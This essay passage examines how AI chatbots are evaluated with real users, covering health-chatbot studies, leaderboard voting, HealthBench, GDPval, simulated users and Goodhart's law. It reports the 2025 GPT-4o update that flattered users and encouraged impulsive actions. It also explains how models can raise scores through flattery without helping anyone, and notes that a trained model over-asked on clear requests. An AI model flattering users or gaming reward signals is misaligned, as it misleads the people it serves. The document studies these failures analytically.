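Failure also affects different people. Investors can back a hundred inventions, lose money on 96 and still make a profit overall. If a clinic adopts a bad screening system, its patients bear the consequences, and most of them never agreed to take part in an experiment. Similarly, a pupil who spends a year at school with a poor AI tutor can't get that year back. It is therefore reasonable to let researchers build general models without first identifying their users, and to expect a clinic or school to study its own users before installing one.

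Chatbots make this distinction hard to maintain, because people can use a new model for anything the day it is released. Someone with chest pain can ask it for advice before any clinic has decided whether to adopt it. The argument from generality excuses developers from predicting every such use. It stops being an excuse once they can see from their own records that many people are asking about symptoms, because by then they know who some of their users are and what those users need.

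## What would user-centred AI development require?

A developer whose records show thousands of people asking about symptoms could start by sitting with a few of them while they ask. Google researchers did this in 2025 for their prototype Wayfinding AI, described in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025). They ran four studies with 163 people and took a language model through something close to the ISO cycle of studying users, designing, testing and redesigning.

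### How Wayfinding AI learned to ask

Between February and June 2025, researchers on a Google project held one-hour sessions with 33 Americans who each had a real health question, such as what was causing their rib pain or vertigo. Participants described what they had already looked up, then tried two chatbots while a researcher asked why they typed what they did. Many found it hard to describe their problem. *Towards better health conversations*, Google's summary of the project (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025), quotes one participant whose method was to "just kind of like throw all the words in there" and see what came back.

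In the first round, ten people compared a chatbot that answered immediately with one that asked at least four questions first, and eight preferred the one that asked questions first. But many participants also wanted advice on managing a condition, and the prototypes concentrated on finding causes and were slow to give that advice. The team therefore built a version that answered immediately and also asked questions.

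In the second round, only one person in ten directly answered the chatbot's questions, although nearly everybody had done so in the first. The chatbot's answers had become longer, sometimes with questions in the middle, and one participant took these questions for "rhetorical questions to consider". The researchers couldn't simply shorten the answers, because people said they liked the detail.

In the third round, the researchers put the conversation and the questions in a left-hand column and the best answer so far in a right-hand one. Six people preferred this, four preferred a single column, and one had no preference. The result was too close to be decisive, but participants agreed that the answer should stay visible. When the researchers hid it behind a button, some people didn't realise they could open it.

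The final version used two columns. The team had also changed the model, training Gemini 2.5 Flash with reinforcement learning, which rewards desired behaviour. The model now asked up to three questions at a time and explained how the user's latest reply had changed its answer. A test of answer quality would probably have missed the fault in the second round, since people were happy with the answers but didn't notice the questions.

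### What users thought of it

In the fourth study, 130 people asked both Wayfinding AI and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash their own health questions, in random order. 90% of ordinary Gemini's first replies contained no questions, while 88% of Wayfinding AI's contained a specific clarifying question. When people wanted to know the cause of their symptoms, conversations averaged 4.96 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with ordinary Gemini.

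People rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful than the other chatbot, better at understanding their goals and better tailored to their situation, and they thought its questions were more relevant. They rated it as more efficient when they scored each chatbot separately, but not when they compared the two directly. They had no clear preference about which one to use next time, which is surprising if one of them had really helped more.

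All of these results are users' ratings. The researchers didn't measure whether the answers were correct or whether anyone's health improved, and they told participants not to act on the information. METR's programmers misjudged how much AI helped them, so a favourable rating is weak evidence of a benefit. The two chatbots also differed in behaviour and layout, and Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much each affected the ratings.

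### SymptomAI: five versions of one agent

A much larger Google study tested whether asking questions makes a chatbot more accurate. For *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 users of the company's Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five versions of an agent, which the researchers assigned at random. All five ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and differed only in their instructions:

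| Version | How it ran the conversation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Left users to decide what to mention |
| Fixed questions | Took a standard medical history, such as when the symptoms began and what made them worse |
| Flexible questions | Sought the same information but could skip irrelevant questions |
| Free questions, running list | Chose its own questions and updated its list of possible diagnoses at every turn |
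| Free questions, final list | Chose its own questions and gave a list only at the end |

Participants could report a diagnosis from a health professional, either straight away or two weeks later. Three family doctors then checked 517 cases to see whether that diagnosis was among the agent's top five suggestions. The diagnosis was among them in 77.5% of cases for the two versions that took a standard history, and in 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions.

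Each of these four versions did better than the ordinary one. Breda and colleagues report that the four were 27.57% more accurate on average, but don't make clear whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. The ordinary version's accuracy would be about 47% if they mean percentage points and 59% if they mean a relative increase. Either way, the improvement is large for a change that required no new training. Some of it may be due to format, because the ordinary version sometimes finished without giving a list of diagnoses.

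The researchers also gave the finished conversations to newer Gemini models, which were only slightly more accurate. A better model could do little to make up for facts that nobody had mentioned, though it might have asked better questions if it had run the conversation itself.

Asking questions doesn't guarantee useful answers. One participant began with the single word "Fatigue". The agent replied with a list of questions, and the participant wrote "Headache". After another list, the agent learned that the fatigue had lasted about a year. The doctors judged that the conversation never produced enough information to support the actual diagnosis, Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder. Asking one question at a time might have worked better here.

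The doctors also wrote their own lists of diagnoses from the same conversations, and SymptomAI's lists were more often right. But the doctors couldn't ask questions, so the study doesn't show that the agent would outperform them in a consultation. The accuracy figures leave out anyone who recovered without seeing a professional. Of the 40,000 people who enrolled, only 1,228 finished a conversation and reported a usable diagnosis.

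People in the Oxford trial left out symptoms and then failed to recognise the right suggestion. SymptomAI dealt with the first problem by drawing out more symptoms, but the researchers measured the agent's list and not what participants concluded from it. Nobody knows whether participants picked the right condition or went to the right place for care.

### Why AI is hard to design with

Designers of an ordinary booking form can draw every screen in advance because they know what the program will do when somebody presses a button. In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) trace the extra difficulty of designing AI to two causes: designers are uncertain what a system will be able to do, often until engineers have built it, and its output may be too varied to sketch.

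Yang and colleagues sort AI systems into four levels of difficulty. The mole classifier would be at Level 1, because it learns from a fixed set of data and gives one of two answers. Its designers can learn a good deal by showing doctors printed screens with invented results. Level 4 systems, such as search engines and news feeds, keep learning after release and produce open-ended output. Yang's thesis, *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design* (2020), concludes that existing design methods work best at Level 1 and worst at Level 4.

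A chatbot may not learn between releases, but its replies are just as open-ended. If the Wayfinding team had tested a paper sketch with a short made-up answer, people would probably have noticed the questions below it. The problem appeared only when a real model wrote long replies to real questions. Teams may therefore need a working model to find out what users need from it, which makes it hard to finish user research before engineering starts.

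Zhang and Hußmann (2021), in *How to Manage Output Uncertainty*, argue that users' problem is not knowing whether the output is right, and that a system's complexity matters only because it adds to this uncertainty. They warn that designers who focus on explaining the system tend to leave the user passively supervising it.

Microsoft's 18 guidelines for human–AI interaction, published in 2019 by a team led by Saleema Amershi, offer practical advice on such uncertainty. Under the guidelines, designers should make clear what a system can do and how well it does it, and let users easily dismiss or correct its mistakes. If the system is unsure what the user wants, it should ask or do less. Wayfinding AI follows this last guideline. The guidelines are a useful checklist before a product has users, but a team can't learn from them how many questions a person with a headache will put up with.

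Applying them also requires designers and engineers to work closely together. In ordinary software projects, the two groups can agree on a specification and then work separately. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) argues that this may fail with AI, because a system's behaviour can change as it learns and the same input can produce different outputs. If engineers at a clinic's software supplier show designers the model's mistakes early, the designers can plan for them and tell the engineers which ones would matter most to patients.

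### Test results that don't say what to fix

Even teams that test their products often don't know what to do with the results. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people whose products use language models, mostly ones built by other companies. The products ranged from medical transcription to municipal services.

Twelve of the 19 described "vibe checks", trying the product and judging it by feel. Some of these checks were quite systematic. The designer of a creative-writing assistant read characters' lines aloud, asked whether they sounded like a real person, and recorded marks in a huge spreadsheet. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts and 13 used automated tests. None reported running a full set of standard benchmarks on their product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for theirs.

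Seventeen of the 19 interviewees struggled to turn results into improvements. One team showed a training chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team accepted the criticism, which they hadn't anticipated, but couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona or the length of its replies. Scores can be just as unhelpful. Another interviewee asked colleagues what they would do if their product scored 0.5 for "groundedness", meaning how well its answers reflect the customer's documents. The best answer was that they would watch for trends.

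Several parts of an AI system together produce each answer, including the instructions, the model, the document search and the randomness setting, so it can be difficult to tell which one caused a failure. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend that teams work out before building how each likely failure would show up and what they could adjust, then record what they try and change one thing at a time. The advice is sensible, but it comes from interviews, and nobody has tested whether teams that follow it build better products.

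Researchers who use benchmarks have to deal with the same interacting parts, but unlike teams that test with people, they can test a different change every night.

### What a test with users costs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new version of a health chatbot helps more people choose the right care. It gives the old version to one group and the new version to another. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly

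n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the share of people who succeed and *d* is the difference the team wants to detect. The 16 follows from two conventions: a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and an 80% chance of detecting one that is.

If about half of users succeed, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. To detect a 10-point difference, the team needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 400 people per group, or 800 altogether. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 1,600 per group. If each trial takes a month, the team can run 12 in a year, while an engineer with a benchmark can run 365 overnight tests.

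Even SymptomAI was too small for some of its comparisons. Its 517 checked cases give roughly 100 per version, enough to detect a difference of about 17 points. The 5.4-point gap between taking a standard history and letting the agent choose its questions could easily be due to chance. Breda and colleagues call the two approaches comparable, but ruling out a difference of that size would take about 1,000 people per group, and the study had about 200.

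Finding suitable participants adds to the cost. About 3% of the people who enrolled in SymptomAI ended up with a usable diagnosis, so a trial that needed 800 such participants would have to enrol about 26,000 people. The study's doctors spent more than 250 hours on 517 cases, about half an hour each. A language model checked the remaining cases more cheaply, and its judgements mostly agreed with the doctors', though it counted diagnoses as matches more readily.

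Small studies are still good at finding common problems. If a fault affects 30% of users, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) that at least one of ten participants will run into it. The Wayfinding team needed only ten people to discover that most users ignored the questions. But a fault that affects 1% of users has only a 10% chance of appearing among ten people, so interviews can easily miss rare but dangerous advice.

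Teams can also test several changes with the same people. Suppose a chatbot has six settings with two options each. Six separate trials of 800 people would take 4,800 people. If the software instead picks an option for each setting at random for each user, about 400 of 800 people will get each option, and the team can compare the options for all six settings. This works well unless the effect of one setting depends heavily on another. It would also help the teams van der Maden and colleagues studied, who often couldn't tell which part to change.

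At $25 each, 800 participants would cost $20,000. A large AI company could easily pay this for an important decision, though not for every small adjustment, and a five-person start-up might struggle to pay it even once.

### Changing how AI developers work

To make such studies routine, developers would first need records of what people say and what happens to them afterwards. Medical tests usually present complete, clearly worded cases instead. On 50 short written cases, Gemini's top five suggestions included the right diagnosis 91.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the 1,228 SymptomAI participants who reported a diagnosis. Records from real users are also hard to share. Google is offering SymptomAI's conversations, with names and other identifiers removed, only to qualified researchers, and is keeping the raw Fitbit data private because it couldn't fully anonymise some of it. Outsiders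 therefore can't check the results as freely as they can rerun a public benchmark.

Training targets would have to change too. If a test requires a diagnosis in the first reply, a model gets no credit for asking a sensible question, so developers would need to reward the result of the whole conversation. Telling a model to ask more questions may not be enough, since Sayres and colleagues cite a study in which doing so made models perform worse. Such instructions worked well in SymptomAI, so the effect probably depends on the task and on how the model asks.

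Hiring more designers would help only if they knew how to work with AI. Xu reports that specialists in human-centred fields often struggle to make meaningful prototypes of AI systems or test their behaviour thoroughly, and that fragmented teams make it hard to coordinate technical and design work. Designers also need to join projects early. One interviewee in the product-team study tries to be "in the room when they're conceptualizing" a product, because otherwise safety is added only at the end.

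Academic publishing can also discourage researchers from studying users. Van der Maden and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 77% of people who evaluated text-generating systems did so mainly to report results in papers rather than to guide deployment. Most of that sample were academics, so the figure is weak evidence about companies. Still, a researcher who spends a year on a trial with 800 people takes a bigger risk than one who reruns a benchmark. Journals could reduce that risk by accepting trials on their design, before the results are in, so that the researcher could publish even if the new system didn't help anyone.

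Companies often fund proper user studies only after they have chosen what to build. Another interviewee said that early projects compete for money within the company, and that evaluations with users matter at that stage only if they help the project win it. A funder could instead pay for a few weeks of research with users and release the rest of the money only if that research found a problem worth solving.

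### Who gets to decide?

In all of these studies, developers learn from users but make the decisions themselves. Participatory design is supposed to give users a share in those decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which people from psychology and computer science checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. The participants then designed better screens on paper. Among other things, they wanted to know where the AI tended to go wrong, what they were responsible for, and how to consult colleagues.

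Testing the AI marker's accuracy wouldn't have produced these ideas. But the exercise was based on the assumption that an AI would do the marking, so participants could redesign the supervision without deciding whether they wanted to supervise an AI.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that most projects consult people about particular details but don't let them make the key decisions. Many projects also use other people or algorithms as proxies for those affected. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) warns of "participation-washing". *RelAItionship Building* (2025) summarises the criticism that participation can benefit designers at the participants' expense and make undemocratic decisions look as if people had agreed to them.

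The critics also point out that taking part in design is work, and that developers should recognise it as such. Google didn't pay SymptomAI's participants, although their conversations made the research possible. They volunteered and received a free list of possible causes for their symptoms, but the company stands to gain far more from the results than any one participant.

Few of these critics want to abandon participation. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* calls for consultation suited to the setting, long-term commitments to the people involved, and a shared database of participatory projects that failed. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) argues that participation can empower people, but that organisers must ask who mainly benefits. Other researchers have responded by studying what projects do in practice and developing ways to judge whether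 they give participants power.

Consultation can be enough for some decisions. The people who tried Wayfinding AI had no vote, but their reactions changed the product, and choosing between a one-column and a two-column layout hardly requires a vote. Letting AI mark exams is different, because a wrong mark could prevent a student from getting a degree. Students and teachers should be able to reject that plan as well as comment on the interface. To avoid token participation, a team could write down before the first workshop which decisions participants can change and whether they can stop the project.

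## Can users be built into the scores that models are optimised for?

Even a team that gives its participants real power can't consult them about every adjustment to a model, because engineers test too many. One compromise is to optimise a score that depends on users. Developers can record which answers people prefer, set tasks that resemble real work, simulate users, or measure how well people do with a model's help. Scores that come closer to measuring benefit usually cost more.

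### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, ranks models by votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Visitors can ask about anything, so their questions are closer to real use than exam questions are.

The site can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, because a model that faced weak opponents would look too good. Instead it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each AI model gets a rating, *R*, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

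P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Software then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. Under the formula, a model with a 100-point lead should win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, of comparisons. A model with a 20-point lead should win only 53%, an advantage most users would hardly notice.

Giving each model a single rating also assumes the results for different pairs of models are consistent with each other. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should beat C about 76% of the time. But A might be better at code and C at poems, in which case their ratings would depend on how many programmers and poets happened to vote.

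### Private tests and unequal data

Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025.

This practice can raise a score even if none of the versions is better than the others. If all 27 are equally good and chance typically shifts each rating by 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. New votes after release would gradually correct the error if the organisers didn't count the old ones. If the versions really differ, the company also learns which one voters like best, a chance its rivals don't get. Singh and colleagues add that there is no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard is the one customers can use.

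Companies also received very different amounts of data from the site. The researchers estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights together got 29.7%. This data is valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

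That experiment shows that a developer can train a model for the Arena, but it doesn't show that the model became worse at anything else. If Arena visitors ask what most people ask, some of the gain may be useful. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose that their experience there prompted the study. Their main recommendations, which would be easy to adopt, are to publish every score, including those from private tests, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once.

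Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, has tried to choose voters more carefully for its leaderboard, *HUMAINE*. It recruits participants, weights their answers to match census data, and requires conversations of at least three turns. This should make the votes more representative, but voters can still prefer a wrong answer.

In *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (Mitts, 2025), a researcher at Meta showed people an AI system's answers to questions about short videos. People often assumed wrong answers were right. When they disagreed with the system, some doubted their own judgement or made up reasons why the system might be correct.

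### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Four days later, the company started to withdraw it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with the update. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals rate them, and the software adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

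A small example shows how an added signal can change what a model learns. Say a user wants to put all their savings into a doubtful business. An honest reply gets 8 out of 10 from the main reward signal and 5 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply gets 4 and 9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

honest: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering: 4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w

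The honest reply scores higher when *w* is below one half. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though nobody intended this.

OpenAI believes the actual update did something similar by weakening the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The thumbs signal was one of several changes that, in the company's early assessment, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI published no measurements of how much each one contributed.

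Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it in a small trial. Users seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good too. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI had its users' approval but didn't understand well enough what they were using the model for. A click records how a reply seemed at the time, and someone with a bad business plan may like a chatbot's praise until the business runs out of money. OpenAI later wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. Interviewing those people might have led the company to write a test for flattery, which its release process lacked.

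In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help only where people eventually discover that the model's advice was bad.

### Tasks written by doctors and other professionals

Developers can rely less on users' approval if experts decide in advance what a good answer should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark, for example, consists of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own marking scheme written by doctors. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 doctors who had worked in 60 countries helped to build the benchmark.

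The model writes the next reply in a conversation, and another language model marks it. For a message about chest pain, a marking scheme might give 7 points for advising the person to call an ambulance and 4 for asking when the pain began. It might subtract 5 for recommending a drug without knowing the person's history. A reply that advises calling an ambulance but also recommends a drug without knowing the history, and doesn't ask when the pain began, would get 2 of the 11 available points, or 18%.

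Leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average. A model that averages 60% might score only 40% on the worst of several attempts at the same question. The lower figure matters because a patient usually reads only one attempt. According to the survey, models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and seeking missing context.

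HealthBench compared the AI marker's verdicts with doctors' but didn't test whether patients make better decisions with a higher-scoring model. No patient reads the reply, so a model could get full marks for an answer that a frightened person would misunderstand. The conversations are also written in advance, so a model gets credit for asking a good question but never has to respond to what the user says next.

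*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to office work. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product an expert delivered. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

Other experts in the same occupation marked a subset of 220 tasks by comparing the products without being told which came from a person. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons, though newer models have since overtaken it. The markers could sometimes guess which model had produced a document. OpenAI's models, for example, used many dashes, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

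This marking is slow. Each comparison took an expert more than an hour, and each model needed nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in total. That is about a year's full-time work for one expert. OpenAI therefore trained an automated marker, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human marking.

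They also estimated how much time workers would save by trying a model first and doing the task themselves if the result wasn't good enough. If reviewing the model's work takes *t* hours, a share *a* of its products is acceptable, and the worker needs *h* hours alone, the expected time is

t + (1 − a)h

If review takes one hour, 47.6% of products are acceptable and the task takes seven hours, this comes to about 4.7 hours, a saving of a third. But the formula assumes that workers can recognise a bad product. If they accept a report with a hidden mistake, they save more time but their client bears the consequences.

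Patwardhan and colleagues calculated these savings without timing people using the models. METR's programmers also seemed likely to save time, but researchers who timed them found that they took longer with AI. GDPval also gives models the full context at the start, whereas an employee often has to work out what the manager wants. The models did worse when they had less context.

### Training on a whole conversation

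Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) designed *CollabLLM*, a training method that rewards the result of a whole conversation instead of each reply. Their software takes a possible reply, has a simulated user continue the conversation from there several times, and values the reply by how those conversations turn out:

value of a reply = average of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

The length penalty grows with the amount of text in the conversation, and a language model rates engagement.

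A user might ask for a short article without mentioning its tone. If the model guesses the tone, 3 in 10 simulated conversations might end well. If it asks first, 7 in 10 might, but with an extra length penalty of 0.1. Ignoring engagement, guessing scores 0.3 and asking scores 0.6, so training favours asking. A system that scored only the immediate reply would give the question zero, because it contains no article.

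In simulations, the trained model performed 18.5% better on average than the best alternative. This is a relative gain, and the tasks were hard for such a small model. On difficult mathematics, for instance, its accuracy was 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the same model with instructions to ask questions. The trained model also asked questions a little too often. On a separate test, it failed to answer directly in about 28% of cases where the request was already clear, up from about 10% before training.

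Wu and colleagues then tested the trained model with 201 online workers, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those who used the original. This is a better check than most benchmarks get, but the writers rated their own documents, and nobody else judged their quality.

### Do simulated users prepare a model for real ones?

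The simulated patients in the Oxford trial poorly predicted how real people would do, but simulated users might still be useful for training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a person, which is the usual approach. Another was trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

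They compared each trained assistant with the original, first on WildBench, a benchmark that AI judges marked, and then in a study with 283 people:

| Simulated user in training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to act like a person | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Model trained on people's real messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

An assistant that is no better than the original would win 50% of the time. Real people therefore saw no benefit from training with the usual kind of simulator, although the benchmark showed a modest one. Training with the more realistic simulator did help, but less than the benchmark suggested. (The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the judges used checklists and the people gave preferences.)

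Using a larger model to simulate the user didn't help on the benchmark. Suh and colleagues think that such a simulator is too cooperative and predictable, so the assistant never learns to cope with people who skip steps or phrase things confusingly. The realistic simulator helped mostly with open-ended work such as creative writing. For mathematics and code, where an answer is right or wrong, the choice of simulator made no significant difference.

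This means that gains in simulation need checking with people, though it doesn't refute CollabLLM, whose simulated users were also actors but whose tasks and training were different. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reached the same conclusion after comparing 31 simulators with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start than the people did and complained less when things went wrong, and many also rated the service more generously. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one simulated customer with another changed the same AI agent's success rate by almost 9 points.

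### What ImpactBench adds

Most of these scores measure whether the user gets a good output. A pupil who gets a perfect essay from a chatbot may have learned nothing, but the essay would count as a success on GDPval. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (October 2026) built *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* to measure such effects on users.

The benchmark combines 809 criteria from 26 sources. Of the criteria, 460 describe something a model should do, such as encouraging a user to reason independently, and 349 describe something it should avoid, such as excessive flattery. For each criterion, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model played the user for up to six turns, and a third judged whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations.

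The models did what they should in 68.7% of the tests for good behaviour and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for harmful behaviour. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time. They typically failed by doing the student's work.

These figures don't show how often chatbots harm people in ordinary use, because the simulated users were told to provoke a failure and to change tactics if the model resisted. Experts who reviewed a sample of conversations judged the pressure significant or extreme in about 71% of them. Claude Sonnet 5, which played the users, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which was the judge, were also among the ten models tested.

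Experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But they read transcripts of simulated conversations, so they could confirm only that a behaviour had occurred. To learn whether the behaviour affects anybody, researchers would have to give pupils different chatbots for a term and then set them an exam to take without a chatbot.

Whether a behaviour is harmful can also depend on the user. ImpactBench treats it as a weakness when a model recommends one of two jobs before helping the user think through the choice. Many people would want that help, but someone who has already thought about the choice for a month may just want an opinion. Similarly, a model probably should write a shopkeeper's letter to a supplier, even though it shouldn't write a pupil's essay. The separate scenarios for teenagers and adults address only part of this problem.

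### Putting people in the test

The most direct solution is to score people and AI together. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call this a "centaur" evaluation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes it as a task that a person and an AI system solve jointly, with a set interface and scoring rule. Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that tests without people steer developers towards replacing workers, and that joint tests would steer them towards helping workers.

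A joint test can favour a model that a model-alone leaderboard would rank lower. Suppose one mole classifier gets 90 of 100 photographs right and makes all its mistakes on the 15 blurred ones. The dermatologist learns to ignore it on those 15 and gets 12 of them right alone, so together they get 85 + 12 = 97 right. A second classifier gets 93 right, but its seven mistakes follow no pattern. If the dermatologist can't tell when to overrule it and accepts every answer, they get 93 right together.

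*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found this kind of effect. Kulveit and colleagues propose keeping ordinary benchmarks for basic screening, using simulated partners for quick improvements, and using real participants for systems close to release. They would also test how people perform without AI, before and after using it, to see whether they have learned anything, which few existing benchmarks measure.

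*CentaurEval* is a working example for programming, built on problems that neither people nor models can easily solve alone. Five language models working alone passed 0.67% of the tests, and people working alone passed 18.89%. Such problems are good for comparing assistants because they leave plenty of room for teamwork to help. For the same reason, they would exaggerate how much AI helps with everyday programming, much of which a person or a model could do alone.

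Haupt and Brynjolfsson's evaluations were still in preparation when the Stanford lab described them, so the case for centaur tests rests mostly on argument. Nobody has yet shown that developers who optimise for joint scores build more helpful systems than those who don't.

### Cost, speed and comparability

Tests with people can cost less than automated ones. Wu and colleagues paid their participants $10 per conversation, or about $2,000 for 201 people. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that running a single agent on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost $2,828. Tests with people become much more expensive when the participants have to be professionals or researchers follow them for months.

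Speed is a bigger obstacle. At the earlier estimate of 400 people per group, a centaur leaderboard with 20 models would need 8,000 people to detect 10-point differences reliably. Each new model would need hundreds more, and their results would take weeks.

Results from different years are also hard to compare. A set of photographs stays the same, but people get better at using AI. If users score 60% with a new model, and last year's users scored 55% with last year's model, the 5-point gain may come from the users' experience. To find out, researchers would have to retest the old model alongside the new one, assigning people to each at random. They would also need to measure participants' skill with AI, and Kulveit and colleagues think researchers should develop such a measure first.

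Evaluations designed for one workplace are even harder to compare. A bank that tests an AI system on its own staff learns whether the system suits that bank, but a second bank with different tests can't use the result. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and the US standards agency NIST, propose that everybody describe their tests in the same way, starting from ISO's human-centred design.

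Experts in an industry fill in a six-part worksheet covering the use of AI, its sector, users, intended outcomes, expected good and bad effects, and measures of success. A language model then expands each use into detailed scenarios in three stages, and people check the results after each stage. Choong and colleagues tried this with experts in financial services, who suggested six uses, such as writing credit memos and reporting suspicious transactions, and the process expanded these into 107 scenarios.

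The worksheet has room for indirect users, which is valuable in a case like reporting suspicious transactions. A bank's analyst may want reports that are quick to write, while an innocent customer needs the bank not to freeze their account. A team that lists both can count wrongly suspected customers as well as minutes saved. But industry experts filled in the worksheets, and they may not know what it is like for a customer to lose access to their money.

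So far the method produces descriptions of tests. Somebody still has to run them and find out whether a system that does well in the scenarios also does well in a bank. Even then, two banks could fairly compare results only if their scenarios were similar enough, and Choong and colleagues say nobody yet knows how similar they must be.

### What Goodhart's law would do to these scores

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Singh and colleagues quote the popular version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

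A simple model shows when this happens. Let a change to an AI system raise its score by *u* + *g*, where *u* is real benefit to users and *g* is anything that raises the score without helping them, such as a more confident tone. Engineers see only the sum and keep the changes with the highest totals. If *u* and *g* are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of the gain that is real will on average be

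σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_g²)

where σ_u and σ_g measure how much each varies from one change to the next. If they vary equally, half of the improvement is real. Once engineers have made most of the useful changes, the remaining ones differ mainly in *g*. If *g* then varies three times as much as *u*, only a tenth of the improvement is real. If the things that raise *g* also harm users, as flattery can, the system may get worse while its score goes up.

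The damage from optimising for a score depends on how many ways there are to raise it without helping anyone. ImageNet's rankings remained valid after years of optimisation, probably because it is hard to label thousands of new photographs correctly without getting better at recognising objects. Votes are much more vulnerable because models can win them with flattery. On HealthBench, a model might gain points by mentioning everything a doctor could have listed, leaving the patient to find the important part. A model trained with simulated users can learn to depend on patience that real users may not have.

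A joint score is harder to raise without helping people, but a developer could still raise it by writing a tutorial that prepares participants for the test's particular tasks. Scores based on patients' outcomes can also be gamed. Penda's patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving inappropriate medicines, so an AI system trained to reduce visits to other providers might learn to recommend unnecessary antibiotics.

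Goodhart's law probably affects every score to some degree, but developers can limit the damage by keeping some measures out of the optimisation, as they already do with test photographs. Engineers could use a cheap score to improve a chatbot every night, and use a trial with real people only to check whether the improvements were real. Before the trial, they could run a cheaper check by testing the assistant on simulated users it has never met, which can reveal some problems before any person sees it. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with an actor did much worse with the realistic simulator, while the assistant trained with the realistic simulator coped well with the actors.

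The check loses its value if developers also use it to choose the best version. Say a company tests ten equally good versions of a chatbot on 400 people each, and about half of the people succeed. Chance will make the top-scoring version look nearly 4 percentage points better than it is, on average, so the company would need a fresh trial to learn how good it is.

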